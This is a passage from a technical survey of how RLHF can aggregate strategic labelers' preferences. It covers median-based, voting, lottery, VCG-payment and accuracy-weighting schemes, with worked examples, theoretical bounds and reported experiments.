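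The worst case also requires labelers to have different favorites but like a compromise almost as much. If most of them share a favorite, following any one of those labelers loses little.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

To avoid the impossibility result, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict what policies can do. They assume that the achievable average feature vectors form a box, which means that the policy can set each feature anywhere in its range regardless of the others. They then propose an algorithm called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate:

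1. For each labeler, find the weights that make their recorded choices most probable.
2. Around this estimate, build a confidence set, a region that very probably contains the weights the labeler answered with. It is narrow in directions where the comparisons were informative and wide elsewhere.
3. Pick one weight vector from each labeler's confidence set and take the coordinate-wise median. Do this for every possible combination of picks to get a set of possible medians.
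4. Score each policy by its value under the least favorable median in that set.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

Suppose the only feature is caution, which the policy can set from −1 to 1. Three labelers have true weights of 2, 0.5 and −3, and their confidence sets run from 1 to 3, from −1 to 2, and from −4 to −2. The median weight could therefore be anything from −1 to 2. The worst case is a median of −1 if the policy sets caution above zero, and a median of 2 if it sets caution below zero. The reward is negative in both cases, so the algorithm sets caution to zero, where the reward is zero whatever the median is.

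If the algorithm had the exact reported weights, no labeler could gain by lying to it. Inside a box, the best policy sets each feature to the top of its range if the combined weight is positive and to the bottom if it is negative. Each labeler therefore cares only about the sign of each feature's median weight, and a false report can never change that sign in their favor, for the same reason that lying to an ordinary median never helps.

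Uncertainty brings back a small incentive to exaggerate. In the caution example, the second labeler could report the right sign but inflate the size, answering as if their weight were 3 instead of 0.5. Their confidence set would then run from 1.5 to 4.5, every possible median would be positive, and the policy would set caution to 1. This would raise the labeler's value from 0 to 0.5.

Such exaggeration can make the group worse off, as the caution example shows. The three true weights add up to −0.5, so moving caution from 0 to 1 lowers the total value from 0 to −0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that exaggeration cannot do this harm because it only preserves the correct sign of the median, but social welfare depends on the sign of the average.

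### Why the geometric median does not fit

The algorithm uses the coordinate-wise median because it combines the labelers' reports on each feature separately. When the feature values a policy can achieve form a box, the best policy can also be chosen one feature at a time. Under the geometric median, a labeler's report on one feature can change the result on the others, so a labeler can misreport to accept a worse result on one feature in exchange for a better result on another.

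Suppose the policy can set each of two features anywhere from −1 to 1. One labeler reports the weights (3, −1), another reports (1, 1), and a third has true weights (11, 1). If the third labeler is honest, the geometric median is (3, −1), because the unit vectors from that point toward the other two reports have a sum of length 0.985, and the median stays at a report when this length is at most 1. The policy then maximizes the combined reward by setting the features to 1 and −1, which is worth 10 to the third labeler. If the third labeler instead reports (1, 1), the geometric median moves to (1, 1) because two of the three reports are now there. The policy sets both features to 1, which is worth 12 to the third labeler.

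The lie moves the combined weights further from the liar's own, from a distance of 8.2 to 10, so a labeler who wanted to minimize that distance would never tell it. Under the coordinate-wise median, an honest report gives (3, 1), and the third labeler gets the full 12 without lying.

The guarantee that El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove for the geometric median therefore doesn't carry over to labelers. It limits how much closer a lie can bring the result to a target, but closeness is the wrong measure here. In a large group, one labeler can barely move the geometric median, but if a combined weight is close to zero, a slight move can change its sign and send the feature from one end of its range to the other. As the group grows, any one labeler is less likely to be able to do this, but the gain from doing it doesn't shrink.

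### How large the remaining gain and loss can be

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, labeler $i$ can gain no more by lying to their algorithm than

$$C\,\kappa_i\,\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

The symbols mean:

- $d$ is the number of features.
- $k$ is the number of labelers, and $n$ is the number of comparisons each of them answers.
- $\delta$ is the chance of failure that the developer accepts.
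- $\kappa_i$ measures how badly the comparisons given to labeler $i$ cover the policies the system might end up with. It is large if some policy depends on features that the comparisons hardly tested.
- $C$ is a constant that the theorem does not specify.

The limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the limit, provided the new ones cover the features as well as the old ones did.

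If all labelers are honest, the loss of social welfare is at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(k/\delta)}{k}} + C\,k\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}\;\max_i \kappa_i^*$$

where $\kappa_i^*$ measures coverage of the best policy only. The first term allows for the difference between a median and an average, and the second for errors in estimating each labeler's weights. The paper states the same limit for labelers who exaggerate in the way described above. It also extends the results to tasks with several steps, where labelers compare whole sequences of actions.

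The next table evaluates these formulas for 100 features, a 5% chance of failure and $C = 1$. Both coverage measures are 5, the lowest value $\kappa_i$ can take with 100 features if every answer's features lie between −1 and 1.

| | Limit on the gain from lying | Loss from using a median | Loss from estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 labelers, 1,000 comparisons each | 1.6 | 3.7 | 82 |
| 50 labelers, 4,000 comparisons each | 0.8 | 3.7 | 41 |
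| 200 labelers, 1,000 comparisons each | 1.6 | 2.0 | 329 |

If no weight vector is longer than 1, the welfare loss in this setting cannot exceed 20, so a limit of 41 or 82 is uninformative. With 50 labelers, each would have to answer about 6.7 million comparisons to bring the last column down to 1. Hiring more labelers raises the values in this column because of the factor $k$.

That factor may come from the proof method. Kleine Buening and colleagues replace the labelers' true weights with estimates one at a time and add up the changes in the median. But the median of a coordinate changes by at most the largest change in any report on that coordinate, so a sharper proof might reduce the factor.

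The constant is a more serious problem, because it contains the factor $2 + e^{R} + e^{-R}$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. The factor is about 5.1 when $R$ is 1, 150 when $R$ is 5, and 22,000 when $R$ is 10, a value that the setting in the table allows. It grows with $R$ because labelers nearly always pick an answer that is far better than the other, so their choices reveal little about the size of the gap. The theorem shows how the limits shrink with more data, but it doesn't give developers a usable number for a project of ordinary size.

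### When the median ignores a strong minority

The claim that the algorithm approaches the best policy also needs a condition on how preferences vary. In the March 2025 version of the paper, the first term of the welfare bound relies on a lemma that the median of a random sample approaches the sample's average as the sample grows. This holds for symmetric distributions but not for many lopsided ones.

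Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a case where this matters. A chatbot advises high school students on college admissions, and its developer asks customers whether answers should mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and would slightly prefer other content, but the information is very valuable to low-income students.

Suppose 80% of labelers give this feature a weight of −0.1 and 20% give it a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.12, so mentioning the grant maximizes welfare. But the median is −0.1, so the Pessimistic Median of MLEs leaves the grant out, however many labelers and comparisons the developer collects. The rule resists exaggeration because it ignores how strongly people feel, even when they are sincere.

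### When policies do not form a box

The algorithm's protection against lying depends most heavily on the box assumption. Without it, a labeler can gain by lying even when data is unlimited. Take answers a and b from the first example, with features (1/2, 1/2) and (3/4, 0), and suppose the system can give only these two, so that more of the second feature means less of the first. Three labelers have true weights (6, 2), (3, 2) and (1, 0). The coordinate-wise median of their honest reports is (3, 2), which favors a. The first labeler prefers b, valuing it at 4.5 and a at 4. If this labeler reports (1, 0) instead, the median moves to (1, 0) and the system switches to b.

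The possible answers to a single prompt rarely fill a box. With 20 features, a box has more than a million corners, and each would need a possible answer, including one that is both as detailed as possible and as short as possible. The assumption is more plausible when each prompt raises only one issue, because the policy can then choose each feature's value on a separate set of prompts.

Ordinary RLHF breaks the assumption in another way because it includes a KL penalty, which limits how far the policy drifts from the starting model. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave this penalty out. With the penalty, the policy no longer pushes every feature to the end of its range. It moves further when the combined weight is larger, so the size of the weight matters as well as its sign. Suppose three labelers give a feature weights of 1, 2 and 3. All of them want as much of it as possible, but the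 median is 2. The labeler with a weight of 1 can raise the median to 3 by reporting 10, and the policy then moves further in the direction they like. Labelers can therefore gain by exaggerating even if the developer knows every reported weight exactly.

### Known features and enough data

The model assumes that each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of features the developer knows. If labelers care about something the features leave out, such as whether an answer is condescending, no weight vector describes their honest answers. The algorithm may then attribute their choices to whichever measured features correlate with condescension. Kleine Buening and colleagues list nonlinear rewards, restricted sets of policies and other models of choice as open problems.

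Labelers also need stable weights to report, which the inconsistent ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues found call into question.

Every labeler must also see comparisons that test every feature. If one labeler never sees two answers that differ in caution, their choices don't reveal how much weight they give it, and the limit on what they could gain by misreporting becomes infinite. Most RLHF theory requires good data only about the best policy, but here the data must cover all policies, because a misreport could lead the system to any of them. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a weaker guarantee, that honesty is nearly the best choice when everyone else is honest, requires the data to cover only the policy that honest reports produce. Labelers cannot worsen the coverage by misreporting, since it depends on which pairs they see and not on how they answer.

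Nobody has yet reported how the algorithm performs with real labelers. The March 2025 text contains proofs but no experiments, and Kleine Buening and colleagues' abstract at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, lists only theoretical results. The paper also gives no procedure for searching through all possible medians and policies, and this search could be slow with many features.

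## Settling each query by a vote or a lottery

The Pessimistic Median of MLEs combines labelers' weights one feature at a time, so it needs a policy that can set every feature independently. Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid this requirement by combining preferences over the system's individual choices. In their model, each query is a prompt with two possible answers, and participants again have weights on known features. They assume the designer knows the weights each participant reports, so the model has none of the estimation errors that complicate the median algorithm.

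### The impact vector

Let $\alpha_z$ be the features of the first answer to query $z$ minus those of the second, and let $\theta_n$ be participant $n$'s weights. A model with parameters $\theta$ gives the first answer with probability $\sigma(\alpha_z \cdot \theta)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the Bradley–Terry formula. The model's impact vector is

$$\psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\alpha_z\left(\sigma(\alpha_z \cdot \theta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right]$$

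where the average runs over the queries the system meets after deployment. The vector measures how much more of each feature the model delivers than a coin flip between the two answers would. Participant $n$'s welfare, also measured from the coin flip, is $\theta_n \cdot \psi(\theta)$.

The earlier pair of answers has detail and caution values (3, 1) and (1, 2), which differ by (2, −1). If the model gives the first answer 75% of the time, 25 points more than a coin flip would, the impact is 0.25 × (2, −1) = (0.5, −0.25). A labeler with weights (1, 0.5) gains 0.375 from this, while a labeler with weights (0.3, 0.8) loses 0.05.

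Each participant's welfare is a sum of the delivered features, weighted by that participant's own weights, so it is linear in the impact vector. A lottery between two systems therefore gives each participant the same expected welfare as a single system whose impact is the average of the two.

### Choosing from a menu

Wojtowicz and colleagues adapt a 1990 result by Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg to describe every strategyproof rule in this setting. For each participant, the others' reports determine a menu of possible impacts, and the rule selects the one that participant likes best. Lying can't get them anything better, because their own report doesn't change the menu. Every strategyproof rule works this way, with the menu containing everything the participant could obtain by changing their report.

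The geometric median fails this test, because an honest report doesn't always lead to the best result on the menu.

The result doesn't provide a method for constructing suitable menus. Nobody has an explicit list of all strategyproof rules, even for lotteries over a few fixed alternatives, so Wojtowicz and colleagues study two families that are easy to build.

### Voting on each query

A participant's weights imply a preferred answer to every query. A designer can count each of these preferences as a vote and ignore its strength. Let $s_{z,n}$ be +1 if participant $n$ prefers the first answer to query $z$ and −1 otherwise. A function $f_z$ turns the votes into a number from −1, which means always giving the second answer, to 1, which means always giving the first. Participant $n$'s welfare is then

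$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_z\left[f_z(s_{z,1},\dots,s_{z,N})\,(\alpha_z \cdot \theta_n)\right]$$

Any such rule is strategyproof if an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely. An honest vote on a query then makes that query's term as large as the participant can make it, and an honest report casts an honest vote on every query. If the rule also follows every unanimous vote, it satisfies unanimity. Majority voting on each query meets both conditions, and so does choosing each answer with probability equal to its share of the votes.

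A labeler gains nothing by exaggerating, because multiplying all of their weights by ten leaves every vote unchanged. In the earlier example with answers a and b, a labeler with weights (1, 0) got the system to switch to b by reporting (1, −1). Here that lie has no effect, since the labeler votes for b either way. These rules resemble the generalized medians that settle each coordinate separately, but they settle each query separately instead, so features can be linked in any way. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule them out, because each query has only two answers and welfare is a sum over queries.

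### Drawing a participant by lottery

A random dictatorship picks one participant at random, using odds the designer fixes before anyone reports, and does what that participant prefers. Nobody can gain by lying, because the participant picked gets what they asked for and the others have no influence. The designer can also draw a new participant for each query, which gives each participant the same expected influence as with a single draw but doesn't let one draw decide everything. Each answer is then given with probability proportional to its votes.

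Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that when voters can have any preferences over three or more alternatives, random dictatorships are the only strategyproof lotteries that never pick an alternative when another is better for someone and worse for nobody. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024) describes this as a mainly negative result, because random dictatorships have high variance and miss good compromises. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a broader class of random rules. Preferences in the two-answer setting are much more restricted, so majority voting on each query is strategyproof there too.

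### One set of parameters for the whole lottery

The lottery can be run by training a separate model for each participant and picking one at random for each query, but Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can usually have the same effect. They average the participants' ideal impacts, weighted by the lottery odds, and solve for the parameters that produce this average. The solution is unique, apart from changes to the parameters that don't affect any query. The exception is when the average lies on the boundary of what is achievable, where a single model can only approach it, with ever larger parameters.

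Suppose nine labelers judge three kinds of query, in which one answer has an extra unit of detail, of caution, or of both. Four labelers have weights (1, −2) for detail and caution, two have (−1, 2), and three have (−1, −1). If the three kinds of query are equally likely, the single model's parameters are about (−0.15, −1.15).

| What one answer has more of | Share of queries | Lottery gives that answer | Single model gives that answer |
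|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 25% | 44% | 46% |
| Caution | 25% | 22% | 24% |
| Both | 50% | 22% | 21% |

The model doesn't reproduce the lottery on each query, because it has only two parameters for three kinds of query. But it gives the same average amounts of detail and caution as the lottery, so each labeler's welfare is the same under both.

### Pooled RLHF as a lottery

Ordinary RLHF can amount to such a lottery without being designed as one. Suppose two of three labelers prefer answer a to answer b. In the pooled data, a wins two thirds of the comparisons, so training sets the reward gap to 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. A model that samples answers by the Bradley–Terry formula then gives a two thirds of the time, as if a randomly chosen labeler picked the answer each time. If a supporter of a lies, a's probability falls to one third, so the lie only makes the answer the liar dislikes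 more likely.

The general result follows from the condition that the fitted parameters $\hat\theta$ satisfy at the end of training:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\left[\left(\mu_z - \sigma(\alpha_z \cdot \hat\theta)\right)\alpha_z\right] = 0$$

Here $\mu_z$ is the share of labels that favor the first answer to query $z$. If the training and deployment queries have the same distribution, this equation means that the trained model delivers the same average features as a system that samples a labeler for each query and follows their choice.

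If labelers also answer without noise, $\mu_z$ is the first answer's share of the votes. Pooled RLHF then has the same expected effect as a strategyproof vote on each query. That vote is a random dictatorship if each labeler also supplies the same share of the labels on every query.

### Why other proofs find that labelers can manipulate RLHF

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single labeler can benefit from lying under existing RLHF methods, and An and Du draw a similar conclusion from the link between pooled RLHF and the Borda count. These results are compatible with the equivalence because they rest on different assumptions about the system and its labelers.

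Whether a labeler gains by misreporting can depend on whether the system samples its answers or always picks the one with the highest score. In the example with nine labelers, suppose one of the four with weights (1, −2) votes as if their weights were (1, −0.5). This changes their vote only on the third kind of query, and the pooled parameters move from (−0.15, −1.15) to about (0.05, −0.90). A system that always picks the higher score now gives the more detailed answer on the first kind of query and keeps its other answers, so the liar gets their preferred answer on all three kinds. If the system samples, the lie also makes the extra caution more likely on the other two kinds, and the liar is worse off overall.

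The lie helps under the highest-score rule because the rewards for all three kinds of query depend on the same two parameters. If training could set the reward for each query separately, picking the higher score would be a majority vote on each query, and lying would not help.

In practice, RLHF is usually much closer to picking the highest score than to proportional sampling. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, show that if a share $p$ of people prefer an answer, the trained policy gives it with a probability proportional to

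$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,p^{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the drift parameter from the RLHF objective, which developers typically set between 10 and 100. At $\beta = 10$, with a neutral starting model, an answer that 80% of people prefer appears 99.9999% of the time, and the two-thirds majority for a above becomes 99.9%.

Even at $\beta = 1$, the starting model can distort the proportions. If it gives $b$ 99% of the time, the trained model gives $a$ only 2% of the time, although two thirds of the labelers prefer $a$. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme form of this effect "preference collapse".

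Slocum and colleagues can restore proportional answers by rewarding variety separately from closeness to the starting model. But in their experiments, quality began to fall before the policy became fully proportional, and a middle setting worked best. They suggest that favoring the majority helps filter out random labeling errors.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that pooled comparisons don't contain enough information to run a random dictatorship over more than two answers. If half of a population ranks three answers abc and the other half cba, every comparison splits evenly. The same happens in a second population where half rank them bac and half cab. A random dictatorship would never choose b for the first population but would choose it half the time for the second.

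Sampling also no longer protects against lies when there are three answers. In the earlier Borda example, where most labelers prefer a but the pooled reward favors b, proportional sampling gives a about 40% of the time, b 46% and c 14%. When one supporter of a falsely chooses c over b, a's probability rises slightly, c's rises twice as much, and b's falls by the sum of the two. The lie benefits this labeler if their preference for b over c is less than a third as strong as their preference for a over c.

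According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers reduce the labels on each pair of answers to the majority label before training. With two answers per query and noise-free labels, this method is also strategyproof. With more answers, it ranks them by how many head-to-head majority votes each one wins, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem again implies that labelers can sometimes gain by misreporting.

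Noise gives labelers a different way to gain from misreporting. In a group of three, a labeler whose honest answers favor a 73% of the time can raise a's overall probability by nine percentage points by picking a every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, with noisy labels, every labeler gains by answering as if their weights were larger, and that no report is best because a larger one always does better.

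This exaggeration is milder than the lies in the proofs of Kleine Buening and colleagues, since the labeler only overstates preferences they actually have. If everyone exaggerated without limit, the result would be the random dictatorship. But noisy choices partly reveal how strongly people feel, and the labels would then lose that information.

Real labels are noisy. In the kidney-allocation data that Wojtowicz and colleagues use, 23% of the comparisons repeat a question the same person has already answered, and people changed their answer on 6.9% of these repeats. They show that pooled RLHF approaches the random dictatorship exponentially fast as labelers become more decisive. But their bound depends on the comparison each labeler finds closest, so a single near-tie can make it weak.

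Finally, a labeler can exploit a mismatch between training and deployment. Suppose the nine labelers' training queries follow the mix in the table, but after deployment 80% of queries are about detail alone and 10% are of each other kind. The lie that failed under sampling now benefits the liar, because it worsens the liar's results mostly on queries that rarely come up. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that developers may not know the deployment distribution.

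### What a random dictatorship can cost

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, for any fixed lottery odds, there are preferences under which a random dictatorship achieves an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare.

Suppose two people with opposite political views care 100 times as much about an answer's slant as about its clarity. The clearer answer leans left for half of all prompts and right for the other half. Each person would always choose the answer that leans their way, so an even lottery between them gives the clearer answer only half the time. Always giving the clearer answer would also be politically balanced overall, and it would be better for both people, though the gain would be small compared with what each has at stake over slant.

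Random dictatorships also ignore how strongly people feel. In the Pell Grant example, the best policy always mentions the grant, but an even lottery over labelers does so only 20% of the time, because only 20% of them want it mentioned. The lottery is worse for total welfare than a coin flip, though better than a majority vote or a median, which would never mention the grant.

### Tests on four sets of human choices

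Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the loss using choices people had made in four earlier projects. The choices were about which patient should receive a kidney, where a charity should send food, whom a self-driving car should spare in a trolley problem, and which of two LLM responses is better. The food data came from 19 people connected with the charity, and the LLM data from 2,387 annotators.

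For each person, they fitted weights to the recorded choices. They then treated the recorded queries as the deployment queries and calculated the impact of each rule. They did not train or deploy a language model under any of these rules. No participant was trying to influence the rules, because the choices had already been made for other purposes. The losses below are therefore those of a random dictatorship when everyone is honest. The tests don't measure how much welfare lying would destroy under other rules, which a designer would need to know to judge whether those losses are worth accepting.

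| Dataset | Features | Welfare loss | Average majority margin | Held-out choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 5 | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% |
| LLM responses | 15 | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% |
| Food distribution | 7 | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 20 | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% |

The welfare loss is how much an equal-odds random dictatorship gives up, as a share of the best possible improvement over a coin flip. The majority margin is the gap between the shares of people who favor each answer, averaged over queries. The loss falls as the margin rises, which is largely a matter of arithmetic. If 80% of people prefer the better answer to a query, the random dictatorship picks it 80% of the time and so captures 60% of the possible gain over a coin flip.

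The trolley figure is the least reliable. In a sample of 200 people, the fitted weights predicted only 60.1% of the choices left out of the fitting, and their probability forecasts were worse than always guessing 50–50. Errors in the fitted weights can look like disagreement between people, so they may have inflated the loss. Wojtowicz and colleagues also tried adding squared features, but only the kidney predictions clearly improved.

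In the LLM data, some annotators were worse off than under a coin flip, whether the rule was the random dictatorship, pooled RLHF or the policy with the highest total welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximize total welfare while keeping everyone above a chosen floor. Their method gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the floor, but it adds up the weights that people report, so people can again gain by exaggerating.

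## Payments and accuracy weights as rewards for truthful reports

A rule that adds up reported values encourages exaggeration because it has no penalty for inflated reports. Medians and lotteries avoid this problem largely by ignoring how strongly people feel. A designer who wants to keep that information can instead discourage false reports by charging participants for their effect on others, or by reducing the future influence of those whose reports turn out to be inaccurate.

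### Charging for the effect on others

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which three economists developed between 1961 and 1973, has three steps:

1. Each participant reports what every possible outcome is worth to them in money.
2. The designer picks the outcome with the highest total.
3. Each participant pays the amount by which their presence lowers the others' total reported value.

Suppose three participants value two outcomes as follows:

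| | Participant 1 | Participant 2 | Participant 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Outcome B | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

If everyone is honest, B wins, and the first participant pays nothing because B would have won without them. If the first participant overstates A's value as 7, A wins by 7 to 6. They are charged 6, because the others now get 0 instead of the 6 they would have had without the first participant. A is worth only 5 to the first participant, who ends at −1 instead of 0.

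Honest winners can owe money too. Without the second participant, A would have won by 5 to 3, and the other two participants would have received a combined value of 5 instead of 3. The second participant therefore pays the difference of 2 and is left with 1, as is the third.

The argument works for any number of participants and outcomes. If $x$ is the chosen outcome, $v_i$ participant $i$'s true value and $\hat v_j$ the value that participant $j$ reports, then participant $i$ ends up with

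$$v_i(x) + \sum_{j \neq i} \hat v_j(x) - h_i$$

where $h_i$ is the most the others could have had without $i$. Participant $i$ can't change $h_i$, so they want the outcome with the largest sum of the first two terms. The designer picks exactly that outcome if $i$ is honest.

This protects against only one liar at a time. If the second and third participants both claim that B is worth 6, B would win without either one, so neither pays anything and each gains 3 instead of 1. The designer also can't return the money in equal shares, because the second participant could then gain by reporting 2.5 instead of 3. B would still win, but the third participant's charge would rise, and the second would get part of the increase back.

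### Reward models as bids

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this to a company that fine-tunes one language model for several groups, such as hospitals in the same city. Each group reports its size and a reward model. The company then trains the language model to maximize the groups' total expected reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

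Rewards in this model cannot be negative, and each group's highest reward must be 1, so a group can't gain by multiplying all its rewards by ten. It can still gain by understating how much it likes its least favorite answer. Sun and colleagues prove that, without charges, such a lie always benefits a group that places some value on every answer and doesn't value them all equally.

Each group pays the VCG charge, with the drift penalty counted as part of the others' total. Suppose there are two groups with one member each. The first group values two answers at 1 and 0.5, and the second values them at 0.5 and 1. The starting model gives each answer half the time, and the drift penalty is 0.5 times the KL term. The first group could lie by reporting values of 1 and 0.

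| First group's report | Probability of its favorite answer | Value to the group | Charge | Value minus charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, (1, 0.5) | 50% | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| False, (1, 0) | 73% | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.63 |

With this charge, a group always does best by reporting both its rewards and its size honestly, and no honest group pays more than the model is worth to it. If the reward models have errors of up to $\varepsilon$, a group of $w$ members can gain at most $2w\varepsilon$ by misreporting its rewards. For common drift penalties, including the KL term, any other charge that makes honesty optimal can differ from this one only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. A developer could therefore deduct the charge from a fixed wage, which suits labelers better than a bill. But the method needs an objective that adds up participants' values, so it does not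 remove the incentive to misreport in MaxMin-RLHF, whose objective depends only on the worst-off labeler.

The main drawback is the extra computation. To find out how the others would have fared without a group, the company must train another model without it, so ten groups require ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The company can reuse checkpoints saved during the main run, but this weakens the guarantee of honesty because those checkpoints depend on the group's report. Or it can stop the extra runs early, which preserves honesty but may leave the company owing the group money.

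The experiments used Llama-2 7B, with one simulated group that wanted harmless answers and another that wanted humorous ones, and a second pair that disagreed about summaries. Groups gained by overstating their size or exaggerating their differences from the other group, and the charges removed the gain in every case. The effect of the charges follows from the theorem, since the policy came from a fixed list of models and the charge was exact for that list. The gains from misreporting are more informative, because they show that groups benefit from simple lies when the reward models are real.

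### Probabilities and advertisements

Labelers can also report probabilities. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024), each labeler divides 100% among the candidate answers according to how much they like each one. A family of averages then combines these reports. For example, if there are two answers and two labelers give the first one 90% and 50%, the ordinary mean gives it 70%, and the geometric mean, rescaled so that the results add up to 100%, gives it 75%. The paper assumes that labelers want the combined report to be close to their own, as in the ideal-point model, but also care about what they pay. Park and colleagues show that their rule maximizes social welfare under this assumption, and design charges that make honest reporting optimal.

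VCG charges guarantee honesty only if the designer finds the exact best outcome, which is rarely possible when the outcome is a trained language model. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, avoid this problem by choosing among a few finished replies. In their setting, advertisers want a chatbot's reply to mention them. A model writes, say, 20 candidate replies, and each advertiser reports a reward for each one. The system then draws one at random, favoring replies that have high total rewards and that the original chatbot would likely have given.

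If $r_i(y)$ is advertiser $i$'s reward for candidate $y$, and $\pi_{-i}(y)$ is the probability that the system would have picked $y$ had $i$ reported no preference, an honest advertiser can expect to end up with

$$\tau \log \sum_y \pi_{-i}(y)\, e^{r_i(y)/\tau}$$

after paying, where $\tau$ sets how closely the system keeps to the original chatbot. Suppose $\tau$ is 1 and there are two equally likely candidates, worth 1 and 0 to the advertiser. The advertiser raises the first one's probability to 73%, expects a reward of 0.73 and pays 0.11 on average. This is the VCG charge for a problem in which the candidates are the only possible replies, so honesty is optimal even when the candidates are poor.

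Soumalias and colleagues ran 1,250 tests using 50 user questions, each paired with two invented advertisers. With 20 candidates, the replies came close to the estimated quality of a fully trained model, using about five times as much computation as an ordinary reply. This worked only when the model writing the candidates was given a short description of each advertiser. The advertisers supply those descriptions, and the proof takes the candidates as given, so it doesn't rule out an advertiser gaining by wording its description cleverly. The user pays nothing and reports nothing, and the system protects their interests only by staying close to the original chatbot.

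Later work relaxes the assumption that participants can put a number on every outcome. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) combines VCG charges with preference feedback for resource allocation in general, not only for language models.

### What money measures

Charges let a rule account for how strongly people feel without rewarding exaggeration, which a median can't do. In the Pell Grant example, suppose eight of ten labelers would each pay 0.1 to leave the grant out of a chatbot's advice, and the other two, who have low incomes, would each pay 1 to have it mentioned. Mentioning it wins, because its supporters would pay 2 in total and its opponents 0.8.

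But how much people would pay depends on their wealth as well as their need. If the two low-income labelers can afford to offer only 0.3 each, mentioning the grant loses by 0.6 to 0.8, although their need is the same. VCG maximizes total value in money, which matches social welfare only if a unit of money is worth about the same to everyone. That is more plausible for advertisers or departments of one company than for members of the public. Sun and colleagues give every group the same highest reward, but this still involves a comparison between groups, since it treats a group that barely cares as if it cared as much as any other.

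### Weights that follow accuracy

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, object that payments involve complicated billing and that existing schemes mostly cover a single round of reports. They pay labelers in influence instead. In each round, labeler $i$ states a probability $r_{ij}$ that the first of two answers to prompt $j$ is better. The system takes a weighted mean of these reports, trains on it and deploys the model. It then learns from customers' experience which answer was really better, recorded as $p_j = 1$ or $p_j = 0$, and updates each labeler's weight:

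$$w_i^{\text{new}} = w_i\left(1 - \frac{\eta}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(r_{ij} - p_j)^2\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of prompts in the round and $\eta$ sets how harshly the system punishes errors. A labeler who believes the probability is $q$ and reports $r$ expects a squared error of

$$q(1-r)^2 + (1-q)r^2 = (r-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

which is smallest when $r = q$. A labeler who believes 0.7 expects an error of 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming certainty.

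Small changes to the update can destroy this property. The follow-up paper, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026), gives an example in which a worker receives a weight of 1 for an error of at most 0.2, 0.5 for a larger error of up to 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A worker who believes 0.6 expects a weight of 0.3 from reporting honestly and 0.6 from reporting 0.8. Hedge, a standard learning method that multiplies each weight by $e^{-\eta \times \text{error}}$, fails more subtly. With $\eta = 1$, a worker who believes 0.7 does best by reporting about 0.81.

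The 2024 paper also calls the median untruthful, because its labelers want the system to select their report and so try to guess where the median will be. This does not contradict Moulin's theorem, which assumes that participants want a result near their own ideal point.

### How quickly the weights find a good labeler

Regret here means the system's total squared error minus that of the single most accurate labeler. With $N$ labelers and $T$ rounds, Hao and Duan prove that it is at most

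$$3\sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}$$

if $\eta$ is $\tfrac{2}{3}\sqrt{2 \ln N / T}$. Regret per round therefore shrinks toward zero, but slowly. With 50 labelers and 500 rounds, the limit is 0.19 per round, on a scale where always answering 0.5 produces an error of 0.25. Hao and Duan suggest weekly rounds, so 500 of them would take almost ten years.

The comparison with one labeler may also make the ordinary mean look worse than it is. If two labelers each get a different half of the questions completely wrong, each has an average error of 0.5, but their mean has an error of only 0.25. The mean does badly when most labelers are much less accurate than the best one, which is also when accuracy weights help most.

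The first paper's experiment used Reddit posts and summaries, but it used random numbers in place of both the labelers' preferences and the truth. In the 2026 paper's simulation with five workers, the most accurate worker had over 90% of the total weight after 500 rounds. When the platform could question only one worker per round, the chance that it chose the best worker rose to nearly 80% after 2,500 rounds.

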